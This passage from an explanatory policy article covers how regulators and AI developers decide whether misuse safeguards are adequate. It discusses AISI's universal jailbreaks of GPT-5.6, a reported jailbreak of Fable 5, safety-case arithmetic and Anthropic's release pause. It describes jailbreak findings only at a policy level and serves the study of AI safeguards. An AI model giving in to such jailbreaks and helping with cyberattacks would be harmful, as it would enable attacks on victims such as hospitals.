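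OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 extensively and publicly disclosed that AISI had broken it, so it plainly did adversarial testing. Whether OpenAI then reduced the risk enough is debatable, because Article 55 gives no success rate or number of hours that would settle the question. The Commission would have to decide case by case, much as US officials did, but under a law that applies to every such developer and with powers that Parliament and the member states have approved.

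The UK relies on voluntary measures. Its government published a code of practice for AI cybersecurity in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards organisation, based a technical specification on it a few months later. Both call for developers to test their systems before release and monitor them afterwards, but as general security baselines they do not set a minimum time to jailbreak. AISI also depends on developers for early access, which it did not get for Mythos 5.1. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is closer to a pass mark because it specifies the attacks a system has to withstand, but no government has to use it.

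### How developers decide

Since none of these rules sets a threshold, developers mostly choose their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model with High capability. For GPT-5.6, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, an advisory group made a recommendation, and the company decided. OpenAI published a summary without the details that might help attackers.

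OpenAI's reasoning starts from the harm it wants to prevent. In cybersecurity, it concentrates on three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack through a flaw in widely used software, and a theft of billions of dollars from international banks. It also wants to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets. It worries much less about narrow jailbreaks than about universal ones.

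By that reasoning, the Amazon technique would be a minor problem and AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 a major one, especially since some worked for long agent tasks. OpenAI still judged the risk acceptable. Its best argument was that Sol could not complete an attack on a well-protected target by itself, so an attacker who jailbroke it would still have a lot of work to do. OpenAI can't make that argument for Astra, which it held back in August because of a possible Critical rating, The Next Web reports.

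Anthropic said it aimed to make Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. This standard is easy to understand, and it avoids penalising a model for dangers that exist anyway. But if every company measures itself against the others, a general decline in safeguards would lower the standard for all of them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a more systematic way to make such decisions. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. Clymer and colleagues' example for AI misuse has two main steps. The developer first measures how much effort skilled testers need to get past the safeguards. It then uses that figure in a model of attacker behavior to estimate how many attackers would give up and how much harm the rest would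 do.

Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use a model for a serious cyberattack, and that without safeguards the model would enable 20 successful attacks that could not have happened otherwise. Testing suggests the safeguards add 100 hours of work, and the developer estimates that 900 of the 1,000 people would give up. If the remaining 100 are no more skilled than the rest, additional attacks fall from 20 to 2 a year.

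But they are probably more skilled, because people who are good at hacking have more reason to persist. If those 100 people account for half of the successful attacks, the safeguards prevent only 10 of the 20 attacks, even though they discourage just as many people. Red teaming can measure the 100 hours fairly well, but it can't show who will give up. A developer could learn something about this from how long banned users keep coming back. It should also show how the conclusion changes under less favourable assumptions.

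A written safety case is useful in a dispute like the one over Fable 5. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on one before the release, they could have checked which of its claims the Amazon report contradicted. If they had assumed that some narrow jailbreaks would get through, this one would have called for a repair. If they had assumed that nobody could get Fable 5 to look for flaws without days of work, the report would have been a good reason to suspend access while experts checked. The case would also need a rule for what to do when an assumption fails, so that nobody had to devise one within hours.

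A safety case doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. Two additional attacks a year might seem tolerable to a company that expects the model to help fix thousands of flaws, but not to a hospital shut down by one of the attacks. Only the company earns money from the release, which is a good reason to let a public body set the limit. Anthropic told the government in June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Warner has called for Congress to create such a process, while Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

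### Anthropic's pause in November

Companies can also decide that their own safeguards are not good enough. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In June, Anthropic had defended its safeguards as the strongest on any model. These positions are compatible because the strongest safeguards may still be too weak for the next model.

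The pause is a real commitment, because Anthropic gives up revenue while its competitors can keep releasing models. But its effect on the overall risk is limited, because it doesn't bind OpenAI or Google and doesn't slow the open-weight models that are some months behind. It may also be hard to sustain if customers leave.

Outsiders can more easily judge the end of the pause if Anthropic states beforehand what would justify ending it. For example, the company could require that a team as skilled as AISI's test the exact version planned for release for a set number of weeks without finding a universal jailbreak for long agent tasks. It could also require that false positives stay below a stated rate. It could then let someone else announce the result.
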